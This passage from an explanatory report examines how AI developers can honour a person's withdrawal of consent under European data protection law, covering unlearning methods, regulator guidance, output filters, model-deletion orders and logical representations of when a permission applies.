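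Removing Ana's data can't prevent this, because the guess doesn't come from her data. Removing the data of everyone who resembles her would discard data those people were happy to share and make the model worse for them. It is more reasonable to stop the system from guessing sensitive facts about named people, which is a form of suppression.

### What a deletion gives away

Removing a person's data can reveal it. Suppose a company publishes the average age of ten voice actors, which is 28. Ana withdraws, and the company publishes the average age of the remaining nine, which is 29. The ten ages add up to 280 and the nine to 261, so anyone who saw both averages can work out that Ana is 19. This happens even though the second average is exactly what it would have been without her.

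Deleting a person's data from a model can reveal that the model was trained on it. In 2021, Min Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker who can query a model before and after a deletion can often tell whether a given person's data was removed. This is sometimes easier than detecting the data from the original model alone. If a woman withdraws her records from a model trained on patients with a certain disease, an attacker could learn that she had it.

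Deleting people in batches helps hide each person's data, because the attacker sees only the combined effect of the deletions. But if the other nine people in Ana's batch worked together, they could subtract their own ages from the combined change and find hers.

Deleting one person's data can also put the people who remain at risk. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that for certain tasks, someone who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions and watching the results. The attack works even if the system perfectly imitates retraining, so exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy. The proof Doesn't show that ordinary chatbots leak their whole training set, because it relies on specially chosen tasks. The paper also proposes a definition of unlearning that protects the remaining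 people and still allows useful operations such as sums.

A developer can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old version and limiting how precisely users can see the model's probabilities. If it has already published the weights, other people will have the old version for good.

### Designs that make removal cheap

Removing a person's data is much easier if developers never train the main weights on data that people may withdraw. Those weights can learn language, or speech in general, from other sources.

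The lookup systems that make Ana's name easy to correct also make data easy to remove. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2023 with SILO, a language model whose weights they trained on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a searchable store. On kinds of text that the training data barely covered, the store closed 90% of the performance gap with a model trained on a broader collection. Deleting a book from the store removes it from later answers without retraining. The developer must also delete the book's entries in the search index and any saved answers that quote it.

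A store works well for text and facts, but imitating a voice is more of a skill, which a model has to learn through training. The developer can train a small add-on module on Ana's recordings while keeping the main weights fixed. When she withdraws consent, the developer deletes the module, and the main model is unchanged. This meets the strict definition of exact unlearning and takes almost no computation, provided that the main weights were never trained on her data.

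X describes several research designs that confine data in this way. S3T trains separate add-on components on different portions of the data. LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, which are short inputs that steer a fixed model. Muresanu and colleagues replace further training with examples that the model reads when it answers. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets each data owner train a module that the developer can later leave out.

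Some unlearning methods also use add-on modules, but they leave Ana's data in the main weights and train the module to counteract it. Xu and colleagues warn in *FIT to Forget* that this can make the data easier to recover, since the main weights still contain it.

Separate modules also have drawbacks. The main model can't improve from what they contain, and a developer with a million contributors can't easily train and manage a million modules. If each module covers a thousand people, the developer has to retrain it for the other 999 when one person withdraws, as with a shard. The developer also has to keep the modules' output out of later training data, or the main model will learn Ana's voice from audiobooks made with her module.

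Some voice systems don't use modules and instead imitate a speaker from a short clip. Such a system may have learned nothing from Ana, so deleting her clip removes her voice until someone uploads another recording of her. To refuse that upload automatically, the developer would have to keep some description of her voice to recognise it, even though she asked for her voice to be deleted.

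## What must a developer do when a model cannot easily forget?

The developer trained its January model on everyone's data together, so there is no separate module to delete now that Ana has withdrawn. The developer's obligations under European law depend first on whether the model itself counts as personal data. Ana's rights cover the files in either case, but they cover the model only if it counts as personal data.

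### When is a model personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because they contain only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects any such blanket answer. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody can point to a record of it, so regulators have to judge each model separately.

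A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, or that a user could obtain such data by asking it questions, on purpose or by accident. The regulator has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

A voice clone fine-tuned on one person's recordings always fails this test. The EDPB uses it as an example of a model that can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce something personal. A general image model might pass if Ana's photograph appeared only once among the millions it was trained on.

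The test covers everyone in the training data, so a model that contains nothing about Ana can still fail because it outputs a politician's biography. A model that passed in 2026 may also fail in 2028 if researchers find a better way to extract training data, even though its weights are the same. A developer that relies on anonymity should therefore repeat the test for as long as it runs the model.

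### Unlawful training and withdrawn consent

Ireland's regulator had also asked the EDPB what happens to a model whose developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The EDPB considered three scenarios:

- The same developer runs the model, which still contains personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether running it is lawful. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests, the earlier violation counts against it.
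- Another company runs the model, which still contains personal data. Regulators ask whether that company checked where the data came from, and whether a court or regulator had already found a violation.
- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running it, so the earlier violation doesn't affect later use.

In the third scenario, regulators can still act on the training itself, even though the developer seems able to break the law and keep what it gained. They can fine the developer or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If the developer can't erase only that data, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. That depends partly on whether retraining would solve the problem.

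None of these scenarios covers the case where someone gives valid consent and later withdraws it, because the training was lawful when it happened. But storing and running a model that contains Ana's data is ongoing processing, which needs a current legal basis.

| | The model still contains her data | The model is anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Training was unlawful | Regulators can penalise the training and may order deletion of the model; running it may be unlawful too | Regulators can penalise the training, but the GDPR doesn't cover running the model |
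| Training was lawful and she withdrew later | The training stays lawful; from then on the developer needs another legal basis or must erase her data | Her rights cover only the files |

The developer will want its case to fall under the second row, but for that it has to prove that Ana's parent validly agreed to AI training in 2015, when few photographers' forms would have mentioned it.

### Finding one person in the weights

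The most detailed advice on what developers should do next comes from CNIL, France's data protection authority. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies the GDPR's rights to any model that isn't anonymous. In CNIL's view, this generally includes large language models trained on public sources.

The developer first has to find out whether the model has retained anything about the person. With a voice clone, this is obvious. With a general model, CNIL recommends searching for her data in the training set, if the developer still has it, and then testing whether the model reproduces what was found. For generative models, the developer should have a set of test prompts ready. If the developer can't identify her data without her help, it should tell her what additional information would be useful, such as a picture, a username or the prompts that made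 the model reveal her data.

This leaves much of the work to Ana. She can make it easier by asking for a copy of her data from the training set, then giving the model half of a caption to see whether it supplies the rest. Even a correct answer may be a guess based on other people's data, or come from a web search the system ran before answering. If the tests are inconclusive, CNIL wants the developer to admit that the model may have memorised something about her.

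CNIL doesn't require developers to keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw later, provided that people knew this when they consented, for example because the developer told them it wouldn't be able to erase their data from the model. A developer that can't identify people also doesn't have to keep its training data in case it needs to retrain. Both rules reduce how much personal data is stored, but a developer that has deleted its training data can't honour people's later decisions by retraining on a corrected copy.

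### Can Ana demand retraining?

Once the developer knows that the model contains someone's data, CNIL weighs how sensitive the data is, and how much harm its disclosure could do, against the difficulty of removing it, including the computing, staff and money required and the environmental effects. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that gives accurate information about people in public office. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In another example, a model built for insurers reveals how much money a man received for his claim, and the developer must offer him a solution.

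Juliussen, Rui and Johansen took a stricter view in *Algorithms that forget* (2023). As Graßhoff and colleagues quote them, they argue that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17, and that developers should comply, because it is the only method "with a theoretically proven guarantee". Their claim about guarantees is a little too strong, since sharding and replay can also remove data exactly, but it holds for the January model because the developer didn't prepare it for either method.

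CNIL says the right to erasure isn't absolute. It treats erasure as mainly a consequence of the right to object, under which a developer may keep processing data if it has compelling grounds. This reasoning works for a developer that relies on legitimate interests, but it fits Ana's case poorly because Article 17(1)(b) requires erasure when a person withdraws consent and no other legal ground exists. That provision contains no test for weighing her interests against the developer's, and cost isn't among the exceptions to Article 17.

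Juliussen and colleagues therefore have the better argument from the GDPR's text when people withdraw consent. A court might still hesitate to make a company retrain a huge model over one photograph, and it could cite the regulation's preamble, which calls for balancing data protection against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. But expense is a weak excuse for a developer that knew from the start that people could withdraw.

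Periodic retraining avoids much of this conflict. Retraining a model for Ana alone is expensive, but a developer can leave her data out of an already scheduled run at almost no extra cost. That run must start from weights that were not trained on her data. CNIL accepts that a developer may collect requests and handle them together at the next training, using a filter in the meantime if that training falls after the deadline for a reply. CNIL sets no maximum interval between trainings, so a company that retrains every two years could leave Ana with only a filter for most of that time.

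CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. A developer that refuses a request because of cost should therefore record the refusal and reconsider it when a cheaper method becomes available. Otherwise, the person who made the request would have to follow the research to know when to ask again.

### What a filter can do

When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's output, provided the developer can show that users can't get around the filter. Filters leave the model's weights unchanged, and Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that they should be more than an emergency measure.

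CNIL prefers a general rule to a list of people who have complained. For example, when a system has no reason to give out personal data, software can recognise personal details in its answers and replace them, whoever they belong to. A list of names needs strong security and can expose the people it protects. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it tried to write certain names. They soon compiled a list, which included a law professor and an Australian mayor who had both complained about false claims the chatbot made about them. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it.

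Filtering a voice is harder than filtering text. The software would have to compare each piece of generated speech with a stored profile of Ana's voice, and any similarity threshold would either let some imitations through or block other women who sound like her. If the product exists only to imitate Ana, the developer should delete it instead of filtering its output.

CNIL also recommends telling people how the developer interpreted their request and what it did, especially if it changed the dataset but not the model. A useful reply to Ana would state that the developer has deleted her photograph and recordings, that the January model still reflects them, that a filter now blocks imitations of her voice, and that the April model will not learn from her data. Replying only "We have deleted your data" would mislead her about the model, even though the files have been deleted.

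### Models she has never heard of

Suppose the developer supplied the January model to an audiobook company, which adapted it and sold the result to the maker of a reading app. Ana opens the app and hears a voice very like her own. She complains to the app's maker, which never had her recordings and may not know whose model it is using.

Graßhoff and colleagues call the descendants of a model "models in the dark". Companies usually know only the supplier before them and the customer after them, so a request can easily reach the wrong company. If Ana writes to only the app's maker or only the developer, her data stays in whichever product she didn't ask about, the model or the app.

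The developer's duties depend on how it distributes the model:

- If people use the model only through the developer's own service, the developer has to change one copy.
- If it gave the model to particular companies, Article 19's duty to notify recipients applies. CNIL also expects it to provide an updated model and, if necessary, to require customers by contract to use that version.
- If it published the model, Article 17(2)'s duty to take reasonable steps applies. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone, since people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. For a correction, as opposed to an erasure, the GDPR has no comparable duty.

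Article 19 also lets Ana ask the developer who the recipients are, which is probably her best way to learn that the audiobook company exists. But a controller only has to notify recipients when it has corrected, erased or restricted data. A developer that adds a filter and leaves the weights alone has erased nothing from the model, so it could argue that it has nothing to report. The filter also runs in the developer's own system, so a customer with a copy of the weights may be using them without it. Regulators therefore have good reason to treat a filter as an incomplete answer whenever there are copies of the weights outside the developer's system.

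Even an updated model may not help, because the audiobook company adapted the old weights and would have to repeat that work on the new ones. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, though the files are very large and nobody can force users to install an update. For datasets, CNIL recommends logging who downloads them and using the licence to require recipients to pass on erasures and objections. The same clause in a model licence would at least oblige each company to pass them on to the next one in the chain.

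### American orders to delete models

US regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the Federal Trade Commission, it misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It also used customers' photographs to develop face recognition technology it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photographs and videos from closed accounts, along with any face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

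In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

These orders are a strong deterrent because they cover the trained model, the valuable part that a company would keep if it only had to delete the files. They also avoid the problem of finding one person's data in the weights. But both companies settled, so no court decided whether the commission could have imposed the same terms on an unwilling defendant. Both cases concerned alleged deception or unlawful collection (the first row of the earlier table), so neither would help someone who gave valid consent and later changed her mind. Neither involved a general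 model with hundreds of millions of users, whose deletion a regulator would find much harder to justify.

### What companies promise when a user opts out

Opt-out settings at the large AI companies mostly take effect from the date a user opts out. OpenAI's setting keeps new ChatGPT conversations out of training. Anthropic told users in 2025 that switching training off would also keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but would not remove the data from runs already under way or models already trained. LinkedIn said in a 2024 notice that opting out would not affect training that had already taken place.

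Anthropic promises to stop further use of old conversations as well as new ones, which is broader than a setting that covers only new conversations. But none of the three offers to remove anything from an existing model. That matches how the GDPR treats the effect of withdrawal on past training. If the model isn't anonymous, though, a company's terms can't take away a European user's right to request erasure from it.

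The date of an opt-out therefore matters. Meta began training on the public posts of adult users in the EU on 27 May 2025, relying on its legitimate interests. Users could object through a form without giving a reason. Someone who objected in April could keep her posts out of that training, but an objection in July could affect only later training. These settings are also available only to account holders. Ana has no account with the developer that used her photograph, so she cannot opt out this way.

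### From consent to objection

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would add an article on AI training to the GDPR. Member states at first resisted the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft of 15 April 2026 that rejected it. The position member states agreed in October restored a version of the article, Article 88bis, which allows legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training.

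The European Parliament must adopt a position before negotiations with the Council can begin, but it still has none, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right wants "a real deregulation agenda". In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

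Supporters want lower costs and more certainty. White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, who expects the package to "boost competitiveness and innovation". Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies if it doesn't let them use data. Another argument is that consent can't work for scraped data because a developer can't ask millions of strangers.

Some member states criticized the change. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law meant to be neutral. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a federation of education unions, opposed letting technology companies train on students' and teachers' data. Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish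 finance opposed the change. The group is small and from one industry, but most of its members opposed a change that would spare them some paperwork.

The privacy group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including use of things people posted decades ago, and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties.

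The first claim looks too strong. According to KIberblick, developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, adopted in final form on 10 November, require that the controller has a legitimate interest, that it really needs the data, and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. The controller must assess all three before it starts. noyb's concern makes more sense as a prediction that regulators will rarely find against the developer when the law names AI training as a suitable case for legitimate interest.

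noyb may also underrate one safeguard. KIberblick reads the Council's text as extending the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If that is correct, Ana could object even to processing that the developer bases on her voice licence.

noyb and the German press differ on Germany's role. noyb counts it among the supporters, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. Both accounts may be partly right, since Germany had been pressing for a looser GDPR and its reported objections concerned other parts of the package, such as cookies and trade secrets.

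### What objection would change for Ana

| | Withdrawing consent | Objecting under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer must ask her | The developer must generally inform her but needn't ask |
| Her reasons | None needed | Grounds relating to her particular situation |
| Refusal | The developer can't refuse | The developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override hers |
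| During a dispute | The processing must stop | She can have the data restricted while they settle whose grounds prevail |
| Her files | The developer must erase them unless another legal ground applies | The developer must erase them if her objection succeeds |

The Commission's original proposal would have been better for her. A Council of the EU summary lists "an unconditional right to object" among the proposal's safeguards, whereas the Council's own text refers to Article 21, under which she must give reasons and can be refused. Meta's form suggests that a large company can cope with an unconditional right. The argument about scraped data supports dropping the duty to ask people first, but it doesn't justify refusing people who object.

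Objection would also make Ana's age less important. If nobody needed consent for the photograph, it wouldn't matter whether her parent had given it or whether that consent remained valid after she turned eighteen. Her age would matter only in the balancing test, where the GDPR gives extra weight to a person's interests if she "is a child" but doesn't specify when. Ana was a child in the picture and an adult when the developer trained on it, so each side could choose the date that suits it. Parliament could settle this by also counting the person's age in the data.

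Her voice would be less affected, because a developer would struggle to show that its interest in imitating one identifiable woman outweighs her interest in stopping it, and laws on digital replicas can require her permission even if the GDPR would not. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the Commission's version also kept the consent requirement where other EU or national laws explicitly impose one.

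The largest change would affect models that already exist. CNIL's practice of weighing the cost of retraining is hard to reconcile with the rule on withdrawn consent, but it fits the right to object, which already involves weighing interests. If more training rests on legitimate interests, developers will have a stronger case for refusing to retrain. Ana's best chance would then be to object before training starts, when the developer can leave her out at very little cost, but she can do so only if she knows the developer has her photograph.

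## How can a system represent when a rule applies?

The simplest way to store consent is a field that holds "yes" or "no". For Ana's recordings, the developer's field would hold "yes" until 10 March 2026, when someone changes it to "no". For the nine days before that, software relying on the field would keep using her voice without permission. After the change, the field would not show whether the developer had consent in January, when it trained its model. It also would not show whether Ana had withdrawn a valid consent or never given one.

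A better record stores dated events and works out the answer for whatever date someone asks about.

### Events that start and end a permission

The event calculus, set out in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986), is one way to represent when a rule applies. In it, events start and end periods during which something is true. The paper's main example is a short history of a university department, in which Mary became a lecturer on 10 May 1970, became a professor on 1 June 1975 and left on 1 October 1980. From these events and a few general rules, such as "hiring someone starts a period of employment", a program can conclude that Mary was a professor on 16 February 1978, although nobody entered anything about that day.

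The program never deletes an entry. Users record that something ended by adding the event that ended it. They can enter events in any order, and in the example a user enters Mary's departure before her promotion.

Another entry states that John left his post as a lecturer, though the program has no record of anyone hiring him. An ordinary database might reject that entry under a rule that only current employees can leave. Kowalski and Sergot object that such a rule confuses the claim that people must have a job before they can leave it with the claim that the database has a record of every job. A consent system could make the same mistake by rejecting any withdrawal that matches no consent on file. It would then discard Ana Weber's withdrawal if the developer had filed her consent under the name Ana Horvat.

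Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives a simpler version of the calculus. Here f is a state that can change, such as "use of the recordings is permitted", a is an event, and the t's are times:

HoldsAt(f, t2) if Happens(a, t1) and Initiates(a, f, t1) and t1 < t2 and not Clipped(t1, f, t2)

Clipped(t1, f, t2) if and only if, for some a and t, Happens(a, t) and t1 < t < t2 and Terminates(a, f, t)

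In words, a state holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it.

To apply this to Ana's recordings, suppose that her parent consented on 15 July 2022, that the consent validly covered both training and advertisements, and that the developer has no other legal basis. Four rules are enough:

- A child's birth starts the parent's power to decide.
- The child's eighteenth birthday ends the parent's power to decide and starts the child's own.
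- Giving consent starts the permission, if the person who gives it has the power to decide at that time.
- Withdrawing consent ends the permission, if the person who withdraws it has the power to decide at that time.

The birthday rule changes who may decide but leaves the permission in place, which is also how European regulators treat it. If a legislature made a parent's consent lapse at eighteen, the developer would only have to add "and ends the permission" to the rule. If a court held that the power to decide passes at sixteen, the developer would only have to change the age.

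The program can now work out whether three uses were permitted:

| Use | Event that started the permission | Later event that ended it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 January 2026 | Parent's consent, 15 July 2022 | None | Permitted |
| Advertisement on 5 March 2026 | Parent's consent, 15 July 2022 | Ana's withdrawal, 1 March 2026 | Not permitted |
| Training on 15 April 2026 | Parent's consent, 15 July 2022 | Ana's withdrawal, 1 March 2026 | Not permitted |

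For the advertisement, the program also has to check that Ana had the power to withdraw consent on 1 March. She gained that power when she turned eighteen in 2024 and has not lost it, so her withdrawal counts. If her parent had written to withdraw consent instead, the check would have failed and the permission would have continued. If Ana consented again on 1 April, the April training would be permitted, and the record would still show the gap in March.

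Whether use is permitted on 1 March itself depends on the version of the calculus. In Shanahan's version, a state still holds at the moment of the event that ends it, whereas Kowalski and Sergot's original version excludes the end points of a period. If the developer stores only dates, a use on the afternoon of 1 March is permitted in Shanahan's version but not in the original. Storing the time of day avoids most of these disputes.

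In both versions, the program assumes that a state continues unless it can show that something ended it. Without this assumption, someone would have to confirm every permission every day. The program also drops a conclusion when new information contradicts it. If someone later records that Mary left in January 1978 and came back in October 1979, the program stops concluding that she was a professor in February 1978. But the same assumption produces stale permissions, because the program keeps treating a permission as valid if nobody records its withdrawal.

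A system can sometimes infer from the record that an entry is missing. In another of Kowalski and Sergot's examples, a university hires Jack as a professor twice, so he must have left in between. Two consents from Ana would be weaker evidence of a missing withdrawal, because people also renew consents that are still in force.

### Two dates for every entry

The event calculus gives the right answer about 5 March once someone enters the withdrawal, but it doesn't show that the developer learned of the withdrawal late. Sripada's *A logical framework for temporal deductive databases* fixes this by giving each entry two dates. Valid time is when something was true in the world, and record time, which database researchers call transaction time, is when someone entered it.

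A database that keeps only record time can show what the developer believed on 5 March, but nobody can backdate an entry in it. One that keeps only valid time can show that Ana's permission ended on 1 March, but not that the developer found out later. With both, the developer's table would look like this:

| Event | Valid time | Record time |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's birth | 1 June 2006 | 15 July 2022 |
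| Her parent's consent | 15 July 2022 | 15 July 2022 |
| Her eighteenth birthday | 1 June 2024 | 15 July 2022 |
| Her withdrawal | 1 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 |

Sripada's method accepts future events, so the birthday was in the table almost two years before it happened. A developer can likewise enter a licence's end date on the day it signs the licence, but it can't enter a withdrawal in advance.

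To find out whether the advertisement of 5 March was permitted, the program uses every row entered up to today. That includes the withdrawal, so the answer is no. To find out what the developer had on record that day, it uses only rows with a record time up to 5 March. The withdrawal drops out, and the program finds a valid consent. Sripada writes this by adding the date of the database to the formula:

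HoldsAt(permitted, 5 March, 5 March) is true

HoldsAt(permitted, 5 March, 11 March) is false

Whether the developer broke the law depends on the up-to-date answer, and the answer as of 5 March affects only how much blame the developer deserves. When someone enters a late withdrawal, the two dates also let the software list every use that looked permitted at the time but no longer does, so that the developer can take down the advertisement.

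Corrections work the same way. Suppose a clerk enters 10 March, the day she read the message, as the date the withdrawal took effect, and corrects it to 1 March two days later. Under Sripada's method, she adds a new entry and marks it as revising the old one, which stays in the table. An auditor can then see both the date the developer originally believed was right and when the developer corrected it. A company may keep copies of the database on several servers. If the correction reaches one copy before the mistaken entry does, the program never relies on the mistaken entry there.

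A late entry can apply from much further back than nine days. Sripada mentions British nationality law, under which a person can become a citizen with effect from birth. Similarly, if a court found in 2027 that the parent's consent had never been valid, the finding would have a valid time of July 2022 and a record time of 2027. The developer would then have to work out what else it had wrongly concluded in the meantime.

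### Repealing a rule and annulling it

Logicians who study law have worked on how to represent when a statute applies. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish abrogation, which usually removes a rule from that point on, from annulment, which removes it as if it had never applied. Withdrawing consent resembles abrogation, and a finding that consent was never valid resembles annulment.

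One approach treats a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline of past and future. For example, suppose a tax law in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for people who earned more than $100,000 in the previous year. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30%. Someone who files on 20 January is subject to the 50% rate, while someone with the same income who files after 15 February is subject to the 30% rate. To apply the right rate, a program needs to know which version of the law to consult as well as when the income was earned.

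The difference between abrogation and annulment appears when conclusions build on one another. Governatori and Rotolo use a chain of four rules with letters for the facts. With Ana's facts filled in, it might look like this:

1. If her parent consented, the January training was lawful.
2. If the training was lawful and the developer kept proper records, it may keep the model.
3. If the developer may keep the model, an audiobook company may use it.
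4. If Ana has signed a separate licence with the audiobook company, the company may use the model.

If the consent rule is abrogated, the program's existing conclusions can carry over into the next version. Annulling the rule should remove the conclusions that the training was lawful and that the developer may keep the model. The audiobook company may still use the model if Ana signed the separate licence, because that permission doesn't depend on the consent rule.

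Deleting the consent rule isn't enough to achieve this. The rule about keeping the model is still in force, and its conditions seemed to hold when the program applied it, so its conclusion would stand. Governatori and Rotolo's method finds and cancels every conclusion that might depend on the annulled rule, unless another rule supports it. A developer could do something similar by recording which consents each dataset, model and product relied on. Without that record, it wouldn't know what to recheck after a court ruled against it.

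The logic also requires someone to label each conclusion explicitly as lasting or temporary. "The January training was lawful" should last after Ana withdraws consent, while "the developer may hold the recordings" should not. People will label "the developer may run the January model" differently because they disagree about whether running a model is a later use of her data.

Governatori and Rotolo had argued that methods for revising a set of rules without tracking time can't handle retroactive changes properly. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, softened that view and showed that, under some restrictions, such methods can capture significant aspects of abrogation and annulment. A simpler method may therefore be enough for a small system, but the system still needs dates to determine which rules applied on a particular day, such as 5 March.

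### Languages and controls

Engineers have built several tools for writing permissions down and enforcing them.

| Tool | What it can express about time | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| ODRL | When a permission starts and ends | Whoever holds the file |
| LegalRuleML | When a legal rule is in force and when it applies | Whoever builds software on it |
| Usage control | That a permission must hold throughout a use | A monitoring program where the use takes place |
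| Attached policies | Terms that follow each copy of a file | Each recipient, or a third party that holds a key |

ODRL, the permissions language from W3C, handles simple date limits well. One of its examples allows a company to distribute a document before 1 January 2018. RightsML, the media industry's standard for licensing content, builds on ODRL, according to IPTC's *About the Standard*. A draft extension from W3C divides a permission into versions, each with a start date and an end date. One example permission covers displaying and distributing a work until 2020, and only displaying it afterwards. These dates are valid times, and the draft defines no record time of its own. If, on 10 March, the developer entered 1 March as the end of Ana's permission, an auditor couldn't tell from that date when the developer had entered it.

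A date limit is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify which event's time it refers to. For Ana, "before 1 June 2024" could refer to when she made a recording or to when the developer uses it. *ODRL enforcement implementation*, a message on W3C's mailing list, makes this objection to a proposed condition that a time must fall between two others. Repeating periods are also difficult to represent because, as Cornejo (2024) points out in *How can recurrent temporal constraints be expressed*, the value must be a date or a date with a time, so a monthly schedule doesn't fit.

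*Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025) notes that W3C defines ODRL's meaning in ordinary prose, so two programs may interpret the same policy differently. For example, if a licence lets a company use a voice after paying a fee, it's unclear whether one payment covers one use or all of them. The paper also notes that duties attached to a permission are conditions that someone must meet before using it. ODRL therefore has no clear way to express rules that data protection needs, such as "you may collect this data, but you must delete it within a month".

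LegalRuleML, a format from the standards body OASIS, describes laws rather than licences. It can mark a statement as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, link it to its legal source text, and record competing interpretations. A developer could use it to store the current GDPR and an amended version together, each with the dates when it applies. LegalRuleML only records the rules, so one program has to work out what they imply and another has to enforce the result by blocking a use.

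Ordinary access control checks permission only once, before someone opens a file. Usage control, as described in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004), also checks during use, so a system can cut off access as soon as a permission ends. Suppose a training run started on 20 February and read Ana's recordings several times over the following month, and she withdrew her consent during that time. A single check at the start would miss her withdrawal, while repeated checks could stop the software from reading the recordings again. They wouldn't remove what the model had already learned.

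The model also lets a use change the facts that later checks rely on. For instance, a licence for five advertisements could have a counter that goes down each time the developer makes one. But repeated checks are reliable only if their information is, and Park and Sandhu acknowledge that getting it from a trusted source in time is hard. Even a program that checked Ana's consent every second on 5 March would have found it active every time.

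The core model gives Ana little say. Park and Sandhu call the person whom the data identifies the "identifiee", but they leave her relationship to the other parties for later work. The model's obligations also apply only before or during a use, so a duty to delete something afterwards falls outside the core model, much as it does in ODRL.

*Specifying a Usage Control System* finds that repeated checks also make a system's intended behaviour significantly more complex to describe. If a permission ends halfway through an audiobook, for example, the designers have to decide in advance whether the software stops in mid-sentence or finishes the chapter. Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues developed a formal version of the model that describes a use as a sequence of system states, so designers can write such decisions down precisely.

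Once a file leaves the developer's system, someone else has to check which rules apply. Researchers call terms that travel with data "sticky policies." ODRL supports them by letting a file's description point to its policy. If that policy names a replacement, software must treat the old one as void and fetch the new one. Ana's withdrawal could then reach an audiobook company that looks up the policy before each use, but not one that saved a copy in 2025 and never looked it up again.

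Encryption makes a policy harder to ignore. In one design from researchers at Hewlett-Packard, the data is sent encrypted, and a third party releases the key only to recipients that meet the policy's terms. But a recipient that has unlocked a recording can copy it. Park and Sandhu note that preventing this requires trusted monitoring software on the recipient's machine. A company that wants to keep Ana's voice has no reason to install that software.

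A policy attached to a recording doesn't carry over into the weights of a model trained on that recording. The developer has to keep a separate list of which files went into which model, and attach terms to the model itself.

### Questions that a program can't settle

Some legal conditions depend on judgment. Under the *Google Spain* ruling, a person can have a link removed when the information is "no longer relevant", but no date in a file shows when that happened. A system can handle such conditions if it can return "ask a person" as well as "permitted" and "not permitted". It can then store the decision as an event, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it.

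The decision also needs a valid time. The notices in that case dated from 1998, and the court ruled in 2014. They might have stopped being relevant on the day of the ruling, on the day he complained or years earlier. Whoever makes such a decision should therefore state when it takes effect. Otherwise, the program cannot determine whether the earlier search results were wrong too.

**Conflicting rules.** Suppose one policy permits the use of Ana's voice in audiobooks and a newer one prohibits every use. An ODRL policy can set whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence. By default, a conflict makes the whole policy void, and a merged policy is also void if the original policies had different settings and their rules conflict. Bonatti and colleagues point out that ODRL has no rule for actions that are neither permitted nor prohibited, so it's unclear what a company may do under a void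 policy. They treat such actions as forbidden for the time being, which is also the safer choice for someone's voice.

In the logic that Governatori and Rotolo use, a program draws neither conclusion from two conflicting rules unless someone has ranked them, and the ranking can change with the date. Their example is the January 2007 water restrictions in South East Queensland, where an exception let odd-numbered houses water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays despite a general ban. A developer could similarly rank a tax rule above Ana's erasure request until the tax rule's retention period ends. But a lawyer has to decide whether the tax rule covers her recordings or only her invoice, and the program will apply the ranking it is given even if that ranking is wrong.

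The event calculus can handle events with unknown dates as long as their order is known. When a scraped photograph shows someone whose birth date is unknown, even the order may be unclear, because the person could have turned eighteen before or after the picture was taken. Cervesato, Montanari and Provetti (1993) studied cases where only part of the order is known and found that learning more about it can overturn earlier conclusions. A developer that assumes the person was an adult should therefore be ready to revise every decision that relied on that assumption.

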